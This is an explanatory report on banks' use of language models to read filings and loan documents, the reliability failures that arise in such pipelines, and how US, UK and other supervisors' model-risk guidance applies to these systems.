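# Language models in financial institutions: reliability requirements and model-risk assessment

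## How financial institutions use language models on documents, and what model risk is

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes text in response to requests in ordinary language. Banks, insurers and asset managers use these models to work through annual reports, loan contracts, bond prospectuses and insurance policies that would otherwise take their staff hours or days to read. Long before language models existed, financial institutions used a practice called model risk management to decide how far to trust a computer model with money. The practice developed around statistical models that calculate a number, such as the probability that a borrower will default, and it is hard to apply to a program that writes prose based on documents.

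### Document tasks

The simplest task is extraction, in which the model finds revenue, debt or a repayment date in a document and writes it into a fixed field. In one version, which credit analysts call "spreading", the model copies a borrower's accounts into the bank's standard template. Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions*, list spreading among the uses of language models in commercial lending, along with covenant extraction and the drafting of credit memos. A covenant is a condition the borrower promises to meet during the loan, such as keeping its debt below some multiple of its earnings. A credit memo is the internal paper in which bank staff argue for or against a loan; asset managers write similar memos about investments. Institutions also use the models to summarise filings, earnings calls and insurance claims, and to answer specific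 questions about a document, such as how much debt falls due next year.

Drawing on their work validating such systems for financial institutions, Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* that much of this is past the experimental stage. Two published case studies show the detail involved. In *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses*, Hamotskyi, Gautam and Hänig (2026) built a system to check whether a bond qualifies as collateral, a task the German central bank has to perform. The evidence is scattered through prospectuses that can run to hundreds of pages, about a third of them in both German and English, and a bond has to meet all six criteria in the study. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, Voboril (2026) built a prototype at the Austrian lender Erste Bank that checks corporate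 loan applications against the bank's lending policy. The model first turned a policy of 90 numbered paragraphs into 36 rules, then compared each application with each rule.

### An invented example

Calder Tools, an invented borrower, is a listed American manufacturer that wants its bank to renew a $150 million loan. The bank's credit team rents a language model from a vendor and gives it Calder's 10-K (the annual report that companies listed in the United States file with the Securities and Exchange Commission) and the credit agreement (the contract for the existing loan). The model extracts the figures and the covenants and drafts a memo that ends with a recommendation on whether to lend.

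The covenant that matters limits total debt to 3.0 times EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation). *FormaFin* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) uses the same limit in a sample clause to explain how lenders monitor loans. Calder has debt of $290 million and EBITDA of $100 million, so its ratio is 2.9 and it narrowly complies. Lenders also want to know how close it is to the limit. Calder's debt could rise by $10 million, or its EBITDA fall by about 3.3%, before it broke the covenant. The 10-K also discloses, deep in its notes, a $12 million legal settlement due next year. Calder will have to borrow to pay it, which would raise the ratio to 3.02 and break the covenant.

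### How long the documents are

Language models process text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. A common rule of thumb, repeated in *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026), is four characters to a token. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens its developer says it can accept at once. Windows now often hold between 200,000 and 1,000,000 tokens, according to *CASHEWS* (2026), though the user's instructions and the earlier conversation take up part of that space.

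A 10-K typically runs 100 to 300 pages (*Enhancing Financial Report Question-Answering*, 2026), or something over 100,000 tokens. *AgenticRAG* (2026) gives an average of 116,715 tokens for the company filings in one widely used test set, and *LEDGER* (Moslonka, de Vitry and colleagues, 2026) gives an average of 126,274 across 4,999 corporate annual reports. The lower average of 73,175 in *Rethinking Retrieval* (2025) comes from a collection that mixes 10-Ks with quarterly reports and announcements of single events.

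A typical 10-K fits into a current context window, but some are much longer. A 10-K is a fixed sequence of numbered items with exhibits attached, and its longest narrative part is usually the section on risk factors. In the filings used in *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026), that section averaged 116,779 characters, or roughly 29,000 tokens. The longest one had more than a million characters, which at four characters per token is over 250,000 tokens, too many for a 200,000-token window.

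### From PDF to memo, and what can go wrong on the way

The model is one component in a chain. Payzun and colleagues point out that a failure in any component can produce a wrong output even when the model is strong, so it helps to follow Calder's documents through the chain.

**Conversion.** Software first turns the PDF into plain text, and the most common errors are in the layout of tables. Human reviewers checked about 1,150 converted tables for Moslonka and colleagues and graded 81.5% as correctly aligned. The digits were nearly always right, so a conversion error tends to put a correct number in the wrong place. If a column shifts and last year's EBITDA of $92 million ends up under this year's heading, Calder's ratio becomes 3.15 and the memo reports a breach that never happened. Conversion can also disrupt the model's output more directly. In the central bank study, stray characters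 around checkboxes and irregular spacing led to repetitive and malformed output until Hamotskyi and colleagues cleaned the text.

**Splitting.** Many systems then cut the text into short passages, or chunks, which can lose context. A chunk from a footnote often makes no sense alone, as *IPO Finance Agent* (2026) found with SpaceX's registration statement for its share offering. The usual fix is to attach a short description to each chunk. That filing was exceptionally long, and ordinary 10-Ks seldom cause the same problem. Credit agreements are also vulnerable because they define their terms in one place and use them in another. The chunk with Calder's 3.0 limit may not contain the agreement's definition of EBITDA, and EBITDA under that definition can differ from the figure Calder reports to shareholders.

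In retrieval-augmented generation, software selects the passages that seem most relevant to the question, and the model answers from those. If the search misses a relevant passage, such as one about a settlement, that passage never reaches the model. Moslonka and colleagues tested three standard search methods on 10,000 questions about annual reports, and the best placed on average only 37% of the relevant pages among its first five results. This measure can understate how useful the results are, since a figure often appears on several pages and one may be enough, but it still shows that searching a financial report is hard. The alternative is to put the entire document into the context window, as the central bank system does. This removes the risk of a search miss, but *Reading Is Not Using* (Liu and Liu, 2026) found that a model given a long document can state a fact correctly when asked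 and still give it almost no weight in its judgment.

**Generation.** The model now writes its answer. An output is grounded if the source document supports every statement in it. A hallucination is an unsupported statement that reads like fact, such as an invented figure or a citation to a page that doesn't contain the cited information. When Moslonka and colleagues asked four openly available models to extract 31 figures from a report in one pass, one model filled many cells with invented values, and fewer than half of the values it gave were correct. Another, asked for one figure at a time, repeatedly got the scale wrong (as in confusing millions with thousands) and found only 15% of the figures. The best of the four found 91.4% on that easier task.

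An answer can be grounded in a document and still be wrong. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) notes that the same quantity can appear in a report's summary pages, its financial statements and management's commentary, and these versions may cover different periods or parts of the company. At Erste Bank, the prototype failed to flag missing covenants in a loan application. The file ended with covenants from an earlier loan, and the model could not determine which loan they belonged to. A memo citing those covenants would have been grounded in the file but wrong about the loan under review.

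Language models also make calculation errors, and these are more common when a borrower has just breached a covenant, which is when a lender most needs the right answer. Hall and Eiers gave models a covenant and a set of reported figures, and asked whether the borrower complied and how much headroom it had. A small open model answered 76.5% of the questions correctly when the borrower had 20% headroom, but only 44.7% when the borrower was 1 to 5% past the limit. The accuracy of a model ten times larger fell from 94.6% to 52.2%. Both models are well below the best models of late 2026, so the drop in accuracy is more informative than the accuracy levels. One remedy is to train the model to translate each covenant into a formula once and have conventional software do the calculation. When Hall and Eiers did this with the small model, accuracy over the whole test rose from 64.8% to 94.8%.

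**Human review.** A person normally checks the draft before anyone acts on it, and the error at this stage is trusting the draft too much. A reviewer who sees a covenant limit quoted word for word will reasonably infer that the recommendation takes the limit into account. Liu and Liu show that this inference is unsafe, although they tested models and did not observe reviewers. In Calder's case, the memo might cite the $12 million settlement with the right page number but recommend renewal as if the settlement did not exist. A reviewer who checked the citation would find the figure on that page and might then approve the memo.

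The number of flags is also a problem. Voboril ran 396 checks on 11 loan applications known to contain policy exceptions, and 106 checks returned something other than "compliant", nearly ten per application, including some duplicates. The prototype caught 11 of the 13 known exceptions and a few that staff had missed, but it tended to raise too many flags. Voboril prefers that to raising too few, though it makes the system's usefulness depend on someone having time to review the flags properly.

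### Model risk and validation

Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. The current American wording is in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three federal banking agencies issued in April 2026. The guidance excludes generative AI from its scope, but its vocabulary is still useful here.

A model is wrong when its design, assumptions or data lead to bad outputs, as would be the case if the bank's system regularly misplaced columns in Calder's accounts. A good model can still be misused. For example, the bank might buy the system to extract figures, test it on figures and find it accurate. If an analyst in a hurry then begins to rely on the recommendation at the end of the memo, which nobody has tested, the risk rises considerably even though the model is the same.

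Validation is the critical assessment of whether a model performs as expected for its intended use, and where its limits lie. It has three parts:

- Conceptual soundness concerns the way the developers built the model: its design, assumptions and data, and the tests they ran along the way.
- Outcomes analysis compares outputs with what turned out to be true. If a default model gave a group of borrowers a 2% chance of default, the bank can wait a year and count the defaults.
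- Ongoing monitoring checks, after the model goes into use, that it still performs as expected when markets, clients or the model itself change.

How much of this work a model needs depends on its materiality, which is its importance to the institution given its purpose and the size of the decisions that rely on it. A tool that summarises news for a staff bulletin has low materiality, but the same tool has much higher materiality if it drafts recommendations on $150 million loans. However thorough the developer's own tests are, the agencies also expect "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by people who know enough to find faults, are independent enough to report them, and have the standing to force changes.

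### Why a language model fits badly

That scheme starts from a model's intended use. A default model has one intended use, but a language model can both extract Calder's debt and summarise a lawsuit, and any employee can give it a new task by typing a sentence. Banks have not agreed on how to handle this. *The do-it-all machine* (Xiao, 2026) reported on their efforts for the trade publication Risk.net. According to the site's *Risk Management* page, only Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, of 13 banks canvassed, put language models through model validation by default. The others, including Citi and JP Morgan, decide according to the level of risk.

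The output is also hard to score. The American agencies define a model as a method that produces "quantitative estimates", and a credit memo is not a quantitative estimate. A validator can look up the correct figure for Calder's debt, but there is no right answer to check the recommendation against, or none available soon. Calder may repay in full after a careless memo or fail after an excellent one, and two good analysts would write different memos anyway. Even a yes-or-no answer can be correct when the system has misread the document. In the central bank study, a bond meets one criterion if its principal amount is fixed, so a system that extracts the wrong amount still gives the right answer if that amount is also fixed. Hamotskyi and colleagues therefore scored the extracted values separately.

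A bank that rents a model from a vendor usually cannot inspect its code or training data, which makes conceptual soundness difficult to assess. The agencies acknowledge this problem for vendor products in general but still expect banks to validate them. Ryt Bank in Malaysia avoided outside models altogether. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025), written by the bank's developers, cites the unclear origin of other models' training data and vendors' update schedules, and describes building a model in-house as a regulatory requirement. That requirement cannot apply everywhere, since Erste Bank's prototype runs on a model from the American developer Anthropic. Building in-house also has a drawback, as Ryt Bank's model accepts only about 8,000 tokens at a time, which is ample for payment instructions but perhaps a fifteenth of a 10-K. Erste Bank relies on contract terms that keep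 client data within the European Union and prevent the provider from training on it. Those terms protect confidentiality but do not show a validator how Anthropic built the model.

Finally, vendors replace their models often. A newer version may score higher on public tests but differ in how it cites sources, when it declines to answer, or how sensitive it is to a request's wording. Payzun and colleagues argue that a bank should treat each replacement as a controlled change and rerun its accepted cases, known failures and high-risk scenarios. The same applies to a new search component or a reworded standing instruction. If the credit team validated its system in January and the vendor switched models in March, the January validation did not test the model now used for Calder's loan.

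## What United States supervisors ask of banks

Three federal agencies supervise banks in the United States. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) covers national banks, the Federal Reserve covers bank holding companies and some state-chartered banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) covers most of the remaining state-chartered banks. All three expect a bank to control the software it relies on, including language models. None has specified how accurate a language model must be, and their joint guidance on models has excluded generative AI since April 2026.

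### The 2011 guidance and its replacement

For fifteen years the standard reference was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC jointly wrote and issued in April 2011. ("SR" refers to the Federal Reserve's supervision and regulation letters.) The FDIC adopted it in 2017. Much of the vocabulary of model validation, including "effective challenge", comes from SR 11-7. Its recommendations also included reviewing every model at least once a year. It was guidance, not a regulation, but large banks set up whole departments to apply it.

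The yearly review burdened small banks most. In 2025 the OCC told community banks that the guidance did not require them to validate their models annually. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the wider revision, cites that clarification as an earlier step.

The three agencies issued the revision on 17 April 2026 as a common text, which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2 and the OCC numbers Bulletin 2026-13. It replaced SR 11-7 and a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring and its examiners' handbook booklet on model risk. A briefing from the consulting firm CRA, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), describes the change as the first reset of supervisors' approach since 2011.

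### What SR 26-2 asks for

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that relies on statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates from input data. The 2011 definition did not contain the word "complex" and also counted mathematical theories. The new definition also excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet formula, and rule-based software that is not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. Dividing Calder's debt by its EBITDA is therefore not a model, even if an important decision depends on the result.

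The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that have many complex models or do business outside traditional community banking. The OCC says the guidance applies to all community banks, subject to those limits, so the threshold indicates relevance and is not a legal boundary.

The agencies assess a model's materiality by its exposure and purpose. A bank can often measure exposure, for instance by the size of the portfolio that the model's output affects. Purpose is a matter of judgment, and the agencies generally see more risk in models that serve regulatory requirements or manage financial risk. A bank may only need to keep an immaterial model on a list and watch for signs that it is becoming material. Material models warrant "more comprehensive and rigorous oversight".

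The agencies separately consider a model's inherent risk, which comes from its assumptions, its complexity and the quality of its inputs. They also ask banks to consider aggregate risk where several models depend on the same data or method. If generative AI were in scope, aggregate risk would matter for a bank that uses one rented language model for covenant checks, memo drafting and complaint summaries, because a fault in the model would affect all three at once.

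Banks normally validate a model before they first use it. If an urgent business need forces a bank to start earlier, sound practice is to tell users the model's limits and to restrict its use or monitor it more closely. The agencies accept different validation methods for different models. Where a validator cannot usefully examine a model's theory, for example, the agencies suggest interpretability measures or "benchmarking to other models". Benchmarking here means running a second model on the same cases and studying where the two disagree, so a vendor's reported score on a public benchmark does not meet the suggestion.

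For outcomes analysis, the agencies refer to performance thresholds that the bank sets itself. They also warn that using a model beyond its original purpose adds risk, and they suggest new analysis beforehand. An analyst who relies on a memo's untested recommendation is an example of such use.

The agencies hold that the principles of model risk management "remain applicable" to vendor models even if the vendor does not disclose its code and data. The bank should learn what it can about the product's design, development data and performance, and should keep checking that the product is accurate and fit for purpose. It may hire an outside party to validate the product. If the bank has customised the product, it should document and justify the changes as part of the validation. For a language model, the nearest equivalents to customisation would be the bank's standing instructions and its choice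 of documents for the search component.

The agencies write that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisory criticism means the formal findings in which examiners tell a bank's management or board to correct something. Rules the agencies adopted in 2021 already bar examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance, so this statement is less of a change than it might seem. In a footnote, the agencies add that they may still act on violations of law or on "unsafe or unsound practices stemming from insufficient management of model risk".

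### Footnote 3

The guidance excludes generative AI in its third footnote, which is attached to the definition of a model. The footnote describes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and places them outside the guidance for that reason. (Agentic AI carries out a series of actions towards a goal, such as gathering documents and then filing a report, with little or no human direction between the steps.) The footnote also confirms that the guidance's principles still apply to traditional statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic.

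The third sentence matters most to a bank. In it, the agencies say they expect the bank to use its own risk management and governance to choose suitable controls for tools, processes and systems that the guidance does not cover. Language models are among these, so the agencies still expect controls on them but leave each bank to decide what those controls should be.

The agencies give novelty as their reason for excluding generative AI, and they do not suggest that it is low in risk. The phrase "any tools, processes, or systems" also covers much more than AI and would include the spreadsheet that the definition leaves out. The agencies do not forbid a bank to apply the principles of SR 26-2 to a language model. A bank that does so is using its own governance practices, as the agencies ask.

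The OCC states the exclusion twice in the text of its bulletin, both times without the sentence on governance. A compliance officer who read the bulletin but not the attached guidance could conclude that banks have no instructions on the subject.

The exclusion also removes less than it appears to, because a bank's minimum legal obligations are the same whether or not a model is in scope. Supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from SR 26-2, but they may act against unsafe practice involving any model. The exclusion does leave the bank to write its own description of good work for a language model, whereas an agreed one exists for a default model.

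### Where the line falls in practice

Suppose Calder's bank uses a language model solely to find total debt in the 10-K and enter the figure, $290 million, in a field. The output is a number, but a copied number is probably not an "estimate". Either way, the system falls outside the guidance under footnote 3 because it is generative.

However, if the bank feeds the extracted number into a statistical model that calculates Calder's probability of default, that second model is in scope. The agencies list input quality among the sources of a model's inherent risk, and the testing they describe includes a critical assessment of data quality. A validator of the default model therefore has good reason to ask how often the extraction is wrong, even though nobody has to validate the extraction tool as a model.

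The drafted memo is a simpler case. The memo tool is out of scope both because prose is not a quantitative estimate and because the system is generative. Adding a sentence that puts Calder's chance of default at 2% would supply an estimate, but the tool would still be out of scope because it is generative. This exclusion is awkward because the memo influences the $150 million decision more than anything else the software produces.

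Suppose a bank trains a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, on old loan files to score how likely a borrower is to break a covenant within a year. The classifier reads text and may use the same kind of neural network as a language model, but it does not generate text. It meets the definition because it uses a statistical method to produce a probability, and the last sentence of footnote 3 confirms that such models remain in scope. If the bank replaced it with a general-purpose language model instructed to answer only "likely" or "unlikely", the task and the stakes would be the same, but the replacement would probably fall outside the guidance. This is uncertain because the agencies do not define generative AI, and a bank could argue that whether the guidance applies depends on how it uses the system.

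The same gap can occur within a single product. In retrieval-augmented generation, the search component usually ranks passages by a numerical similarity score and generates no text. Read literally, SR 26-2 could cover that component but not the language model that answers from its results. In the covenant check that Hall and Eiers built, neither step is a model under SR 26-2. Footnote 3 excludes the language model that turns the covenant into a formula, and the definition excludes the ordinary software that then calculates the result, because it only does arithmetic. Testing the whole chain for the job it does is the sensible response, and the agencies leave banks free to do that.

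### The OCC's framework for its examiners

On 4 November 2026, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54) announced a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use AI in ordinary business, from credit decisions to customer service.

"Super Intelligence", or SI, in the title is the OCC's term for everything that federal law used to call artificial intelligence, together with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The OCC takes the term from an executive order published in October 2026. It covers even a simple program that sorts customer emails, whereas most writing on AI uses "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. The OCC also discloses that it prepared the framework with the help of SI, and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content.

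The framework addresses the generative and agentic AI that footnote 3 excludes from the OCC's April guidance. The OCC explains that the guidance's principles apply to other kinds of AI, and that the framework is "more applicable" to these two. The framework groups sixteen components, each a familiar area of control, under six headings that it calls pillars.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Components |
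|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What follows if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human review and supervision; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who answers for it | Governance and accountability; human review and supervision; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
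| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and recovers from failures | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

Two of the sixteen, human review and cybersecurity, appear under two pillars each.

The main principle is that controls should be stronger where failure would have worse consequences. The OCC suggests that a bank classify each use by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank has given the system, and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication is a poor guide to risk. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. Morrison Foerster's summary of the framework,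 *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists further factors, including whether a decision can be reversed and whether anyone can explain it.

Calder's memo shows how these criteria can lead to different rankings. The tool helps draft internal documents, takes no action, and a credit officer approves everything it writes, so it would rank low on agency and oversight. But it would rank high on consequence, since a bad recommendation can lead to a bad loan of $150 million. The overall rating a bank chooses depends largely on how much it trusts the human review. A review that only checks citations does not justify a lower rating, because it would pass the memo that ignores the settlement.

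The framework distinguishes two forms of human involvement. With a human "in the loop", a person reviews and approves each output before anyone uses it. With a human "on the loop", a person monitors the system as it works and has both the authority and the practical ability to step in. A person who receives hundreds of alerts an hour has little practical ability to step in, even with the authority to do so.

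The component on model risk management partly reverses the April exclusion. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, certain principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for developing, validating and monitoring these systems. Language models can answer the same request differently on different occasions, and vendors update them continually, so a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to features like these. The examiner therefore looks at much the same activities as under SR 26-2, with more allowance for the technology.

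The range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may also depend on how material the use is. The OCC is more specific about monitoring. It suggests that banks look at both average performance and "low-frequency events that could cause material harm". The second check is useful when machines read long documents. If a tool handles 1,000 loan files a year and gets 99% of them right, it still gets ten wrong, and the bank cannot tell from the average whether those were ten misformatted dates or ten missed covenant breaches. To find out, the bank has to search for serious errors deliberately, for example by keeping a set of test files that contain rare and costly clauses. The OCC does not prescribe a method or a number for this.

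The OCC's framework for reviewing banks' use of super intelligence (SI) sets no supervisory expectations, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners should not treat SI as a separate risk category, and they should fit each examination to the bank's size and use of SI. Banks need not state how much SI risk they are willing to take.

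A bank would still be naive to ignore the document, because OCC examiners will use it. Morrison Foerster notes that it gives banks insight into what those examiners may consider. A bank that cannot say what its memo tool is for, who owns it and how it was tested will have a difficult examination. The document has a narrower reach than SR 26-2 because it guides only the OCC's own examiners, and the Federal Reserve and the FDIC did not join in issuing it.

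### State examiners, suppliers and a promised consultation

State regulators had moved first, on 16 September 2026, when the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the umbrella body for state banking agencies, released an AI framework for state examiners. CSBS (2026) describes it as a resource for assessing AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial companies. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the framework contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, and that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks.

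That share is based on the number of banks, most of which are far below the $30 billion mark. The playbook therefore covers many institutions for which the federal guidance on models has little relevance, even for traditional models. PYMNTS's *State Bank Regulators Give Examiners a Road Map for AI Oversight* (2026) presents the playbook as the beginnings of AI oversight without a comprehensive federal rule. Examiners can use the playbook at their discretion, as they can the OCC's document, and a state-chartered bank also has a federal supervisor.

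Most banks get their language models from vendors, so the rules on suppliers may end up mattering as much as the rules on models. Joint federal guidance from 2023 covers each stage of a supplier relationship: planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, ongoing monitoring and termination. In September 2026 regulators proposed new guidance on third-party risk, and in November they extended the comment period. The proposed guidance does not yet apply to banks. Because a bank cannot fully inspect a vendor's model, it can use the contract to secure test results, notice before the vendor changes the model, and continued access to the old version while the bank repeats its own tests.

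In April the OCC also announced that the agencies planned to issue "in the near future" a request for information, which is a formal invitation to the public to answer questions before the agencies decide on a policy. It would cover model risk management generally and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. In July CRA still described the request as planned. It is unconfirmed whether the agencies have published it since, so the consultation may not be open. A request for information would impose no duties on banks. In May the law firm Goodwin nevertheless expected formal guidance, in *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

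The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, through which federal and state agencies coordinate their examinations, had not issued a handbook on AI when the accounting firm BNN wrote *Preparing for AI Governance Examinations*. The firm tells banks to expect questions about AI under existing headings such as information security, compliance and third-party risk.

### Duties that bind in any case

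Guidance is optional, but many laws are binding, and none exempts a bank because a language model did the work. According to the Morrison Foerster summary, the OCC also says that SI leaves a bank's legal obligations unchanged, though its opacity and speed may make it harder to explain an outcome or notice a violation.

A bank's broadest duty is to operate in a safe and sound manner. An unsafe or unsound practice is, roughly, imprudent conduct that exposes a bank to an abnormal risk of loss. Approving large loans based on memos from an untested system could qualify, though a single wrong memo would be much less likely to. The agencies would not need SR 26-2 to find such a practice unsafe or unsound.

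The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that turns down an applicant to give specific reasons, in many cases automatically and otherwise on request. The act covers business loans as well as consumer loans, although a company of Calder's size would have to ask for the reasons in writing. The reasons must be the ones the lender actually relied on. Suppose the bank refuses the renewal and copies its reasons from the model's memo. The memo might cite the covenant when something else in the file produced the negative recommendation. If the credit officer simply followed that recommendation, the bank may give Calder a reason that is true of the company but was not why the bank refused.

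Many banking groups also own securities businesses, which are subject to record-keeping rules. A broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for itself or its clients, generally has to keep communications relating to its business, including internal memos, for at least three years. An investment adviser has to keep written communications about its recommendations and advice for five years. These rules depend on a record's content and use, so a firm cannot discard a memo merely because software drafted it. Whether the firm must also keep the prompt and the discarded drafts is less clear and depends on how it used them. They are worth keeping for validators either way, because a bad recommendation is hard to investigate without the input that led to it.

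None of these sources sets a numerical accuracy requirement, so a vendor that advertises "regulatory-grade accuracy" of 95% chose that number itself. SR 26-2 has no accuracy figure for any kind of model and leaves performance thresholds to the bank. The OCC's framework explicitly imposes no requirements, the state playbook is an aid to examiners, and the laws on safe banking, lending and records do not set a minimum accuracy for models.

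### Flexibility or a missing standard

People in and around banking disagree about whether the April exclusion was wise. Supporters say SR 11-7 was a poor fit because it assumed a model with a stable design and a numerical output. A bank that applied it literally might spend months validating a tool that summarises meeting notes. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an American Banker opinion article critical of the exclusion, also accepts that rigid use of the old framework was slowing thoughtful deployment of language models, and calls its removal sound.

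In July, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, called for lighter regulation where banks use AI in low-risk ways, according to *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026). *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026), by a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues that examiners already have the tools to make sure these systems operate safely, which would make new rules less urgent.

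Critics complain that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it. The same American Banker article predicts that examiners will still ask a bank how it tests and monitors generative AI and who provides the effective challenge, but without a shared idea of a good answer. It adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had found SR 11-7 to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act, even though it was labeled guidance. The article infers that the new guidance may carry more weight than its wording suggests. That inference goes too far, since a finding under that act concerns whether an agency must submit a text to Congress and does not make the text binding on banks. A second American Banker article, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, quotes footnote 3 in full and places the responsibility on banks, which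 may have to rethink their governance from first principles.

Some politicians want more than guidance. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that a group of attorneys general has urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the banking agencies. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop recent changes that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism. The senator was concerned about the growing risk from AI, but the request also bears on footnote 3. If the ban on unsafe practices is the only firm constraint on a bank's language models, its effect depends largely on how readily examiners may invoke it.

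The OCC's November framework has since addressed part of the complaint by giving examiners of national banks a shared list of topics, but it does not specify what evidence is sufficient on any of them. This hardly matters for a tool that summarises the news, where the case for flexibility is strong, but the critics have the better argument when a tool drafts recommendations on $150 million loans. One bank might test its memo tool on 20 old loan files, and another on 2,000 that include every covenant breach of the past decade. Both could report that they had validated their tools, and no federal text specifies whether 20 files are enough.

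## What supervisors in other jurisdictions ask

American regulators left generative AI out of their model-risk guidance, but several other financial supervisors include it in theirs. The Bank of England and Canada's federal supervisor define "model" broadly enough to cover language models. Singapore, Hong Kong and the European Union have written separate texts on AI, so it hardly matters there whether a language model counts as a model in the statistical sense.

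| Text | Does it cover a language model that drafts corporate credit memos? | Legal force | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom: SS1/23 | Yes, at banks that may use their own models to calculate capital | Supervisory expectation | 17 May 2024 |
| Canada: Guideline E-23 | Yes, at all federally regulated institutions | Supervisory expectation | 1 May 2027 |
| Singapore: Guidelines on AI Risk Management | Yes, at all financial institutions | Supervisory expectation | 7 October 2027 and 7 October 2028 |
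| Hong Kong: circulars on generative AI | Usually not, if the memo stays inside the bank | Supervisory expectation | 2024 |
| European Union: AI Act | Yes, but usually outside the high-risk category | Law | 2 December 2027 for the first high-risk duties |

### The Bank of England's principles

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. Its *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023) defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical techniques to turn input data into output. Both the input and the output may be qualitative. A credit agreement is a qualitative input and a memo is a qualitative output, so the British definition can cover the memo tool.

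A bank would probably gain little by arguing that copying Calder's debt out of a 10-K is not the work of a model. The argument would rest on the PRA's description of model output as "estimates, forecasts, predictions, or projections", which does not clearly cover copying a figure. On its page for SS1/23 (2023), however, the PRA applies the principles to all models that inform business decisions, "regardless of technology". It also asks banks to consider the relevant parts of the framework for complex rule-based software that has a material bearing on decisions, even where that software is not a model.

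SS1/23 covers a wide range of models but a much narrower range of firms. It applies to British-incorporated banks, building societies and certain large investment firms, and only if they have permission to use their own models to calculate their regulatory capital. It leaves out insurers, credit unions and the British branches of foreign banks, although the PRA suggests that firms without such permission, and foreign branches, may find the principles useful. Many more firms answer to the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how they treat customers and markets. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gives them examples of good and poor practice, drawn partly from the regulator's supervisory work and its live testing of AI.

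SS1/23 is an expectation, not a rule, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes it as having "enforcement bite". By contrast, the American agencies have said that departing from SR 26-2 will not in itself bring criticism. In April 2026, the PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) clarified that the expectations are not conditions for getting a capital model approved. The same amendments widened their use from 16 April, when firms with approved capital models also had to start assessing their stress-test models against SS1/23, according to the PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026).

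Under SS1/23, a bank places each model in a tier according to its materiality and complexity. The PRA sees more risk in models that use unstructured data, are hard to explain, or produce results that are hard to reproduce. A language model reading contracts has all three features, so the bank would have to justify a low complexity rating. The tier determines how deeply independent reviewers examine the model and how often the bank monitors it.

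Before use, developers test the model on real past observations and plausible future scenarios. They also carry out sensitivity analysis, changing the inputs and observing the output to find the limits within which the model performs acceptably. This method suits documents well, although the PRA evidently had statistical models in mind. For example, a bank could vary document length and might find that its tool works on filings of 60,000 tokens but becomes unreliable at 150,000. The board sets thresholds for acceptable performance, and later monitoring checks the model against them. Monitoring should also show whether staff have begun to use the model for other purposes.

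Banks that use a vendor model must make sure that someone has validated it to their own standards and that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant. They must also validate their own use of the model and analyse its performance "using their own outcomes". The first two duties are difficult when the vendor of a language model keeps its training data secret. Banks can carry out the other two with their own loan files, but a vendor's benchmark score would not satisfy the requirement to analyse performance.

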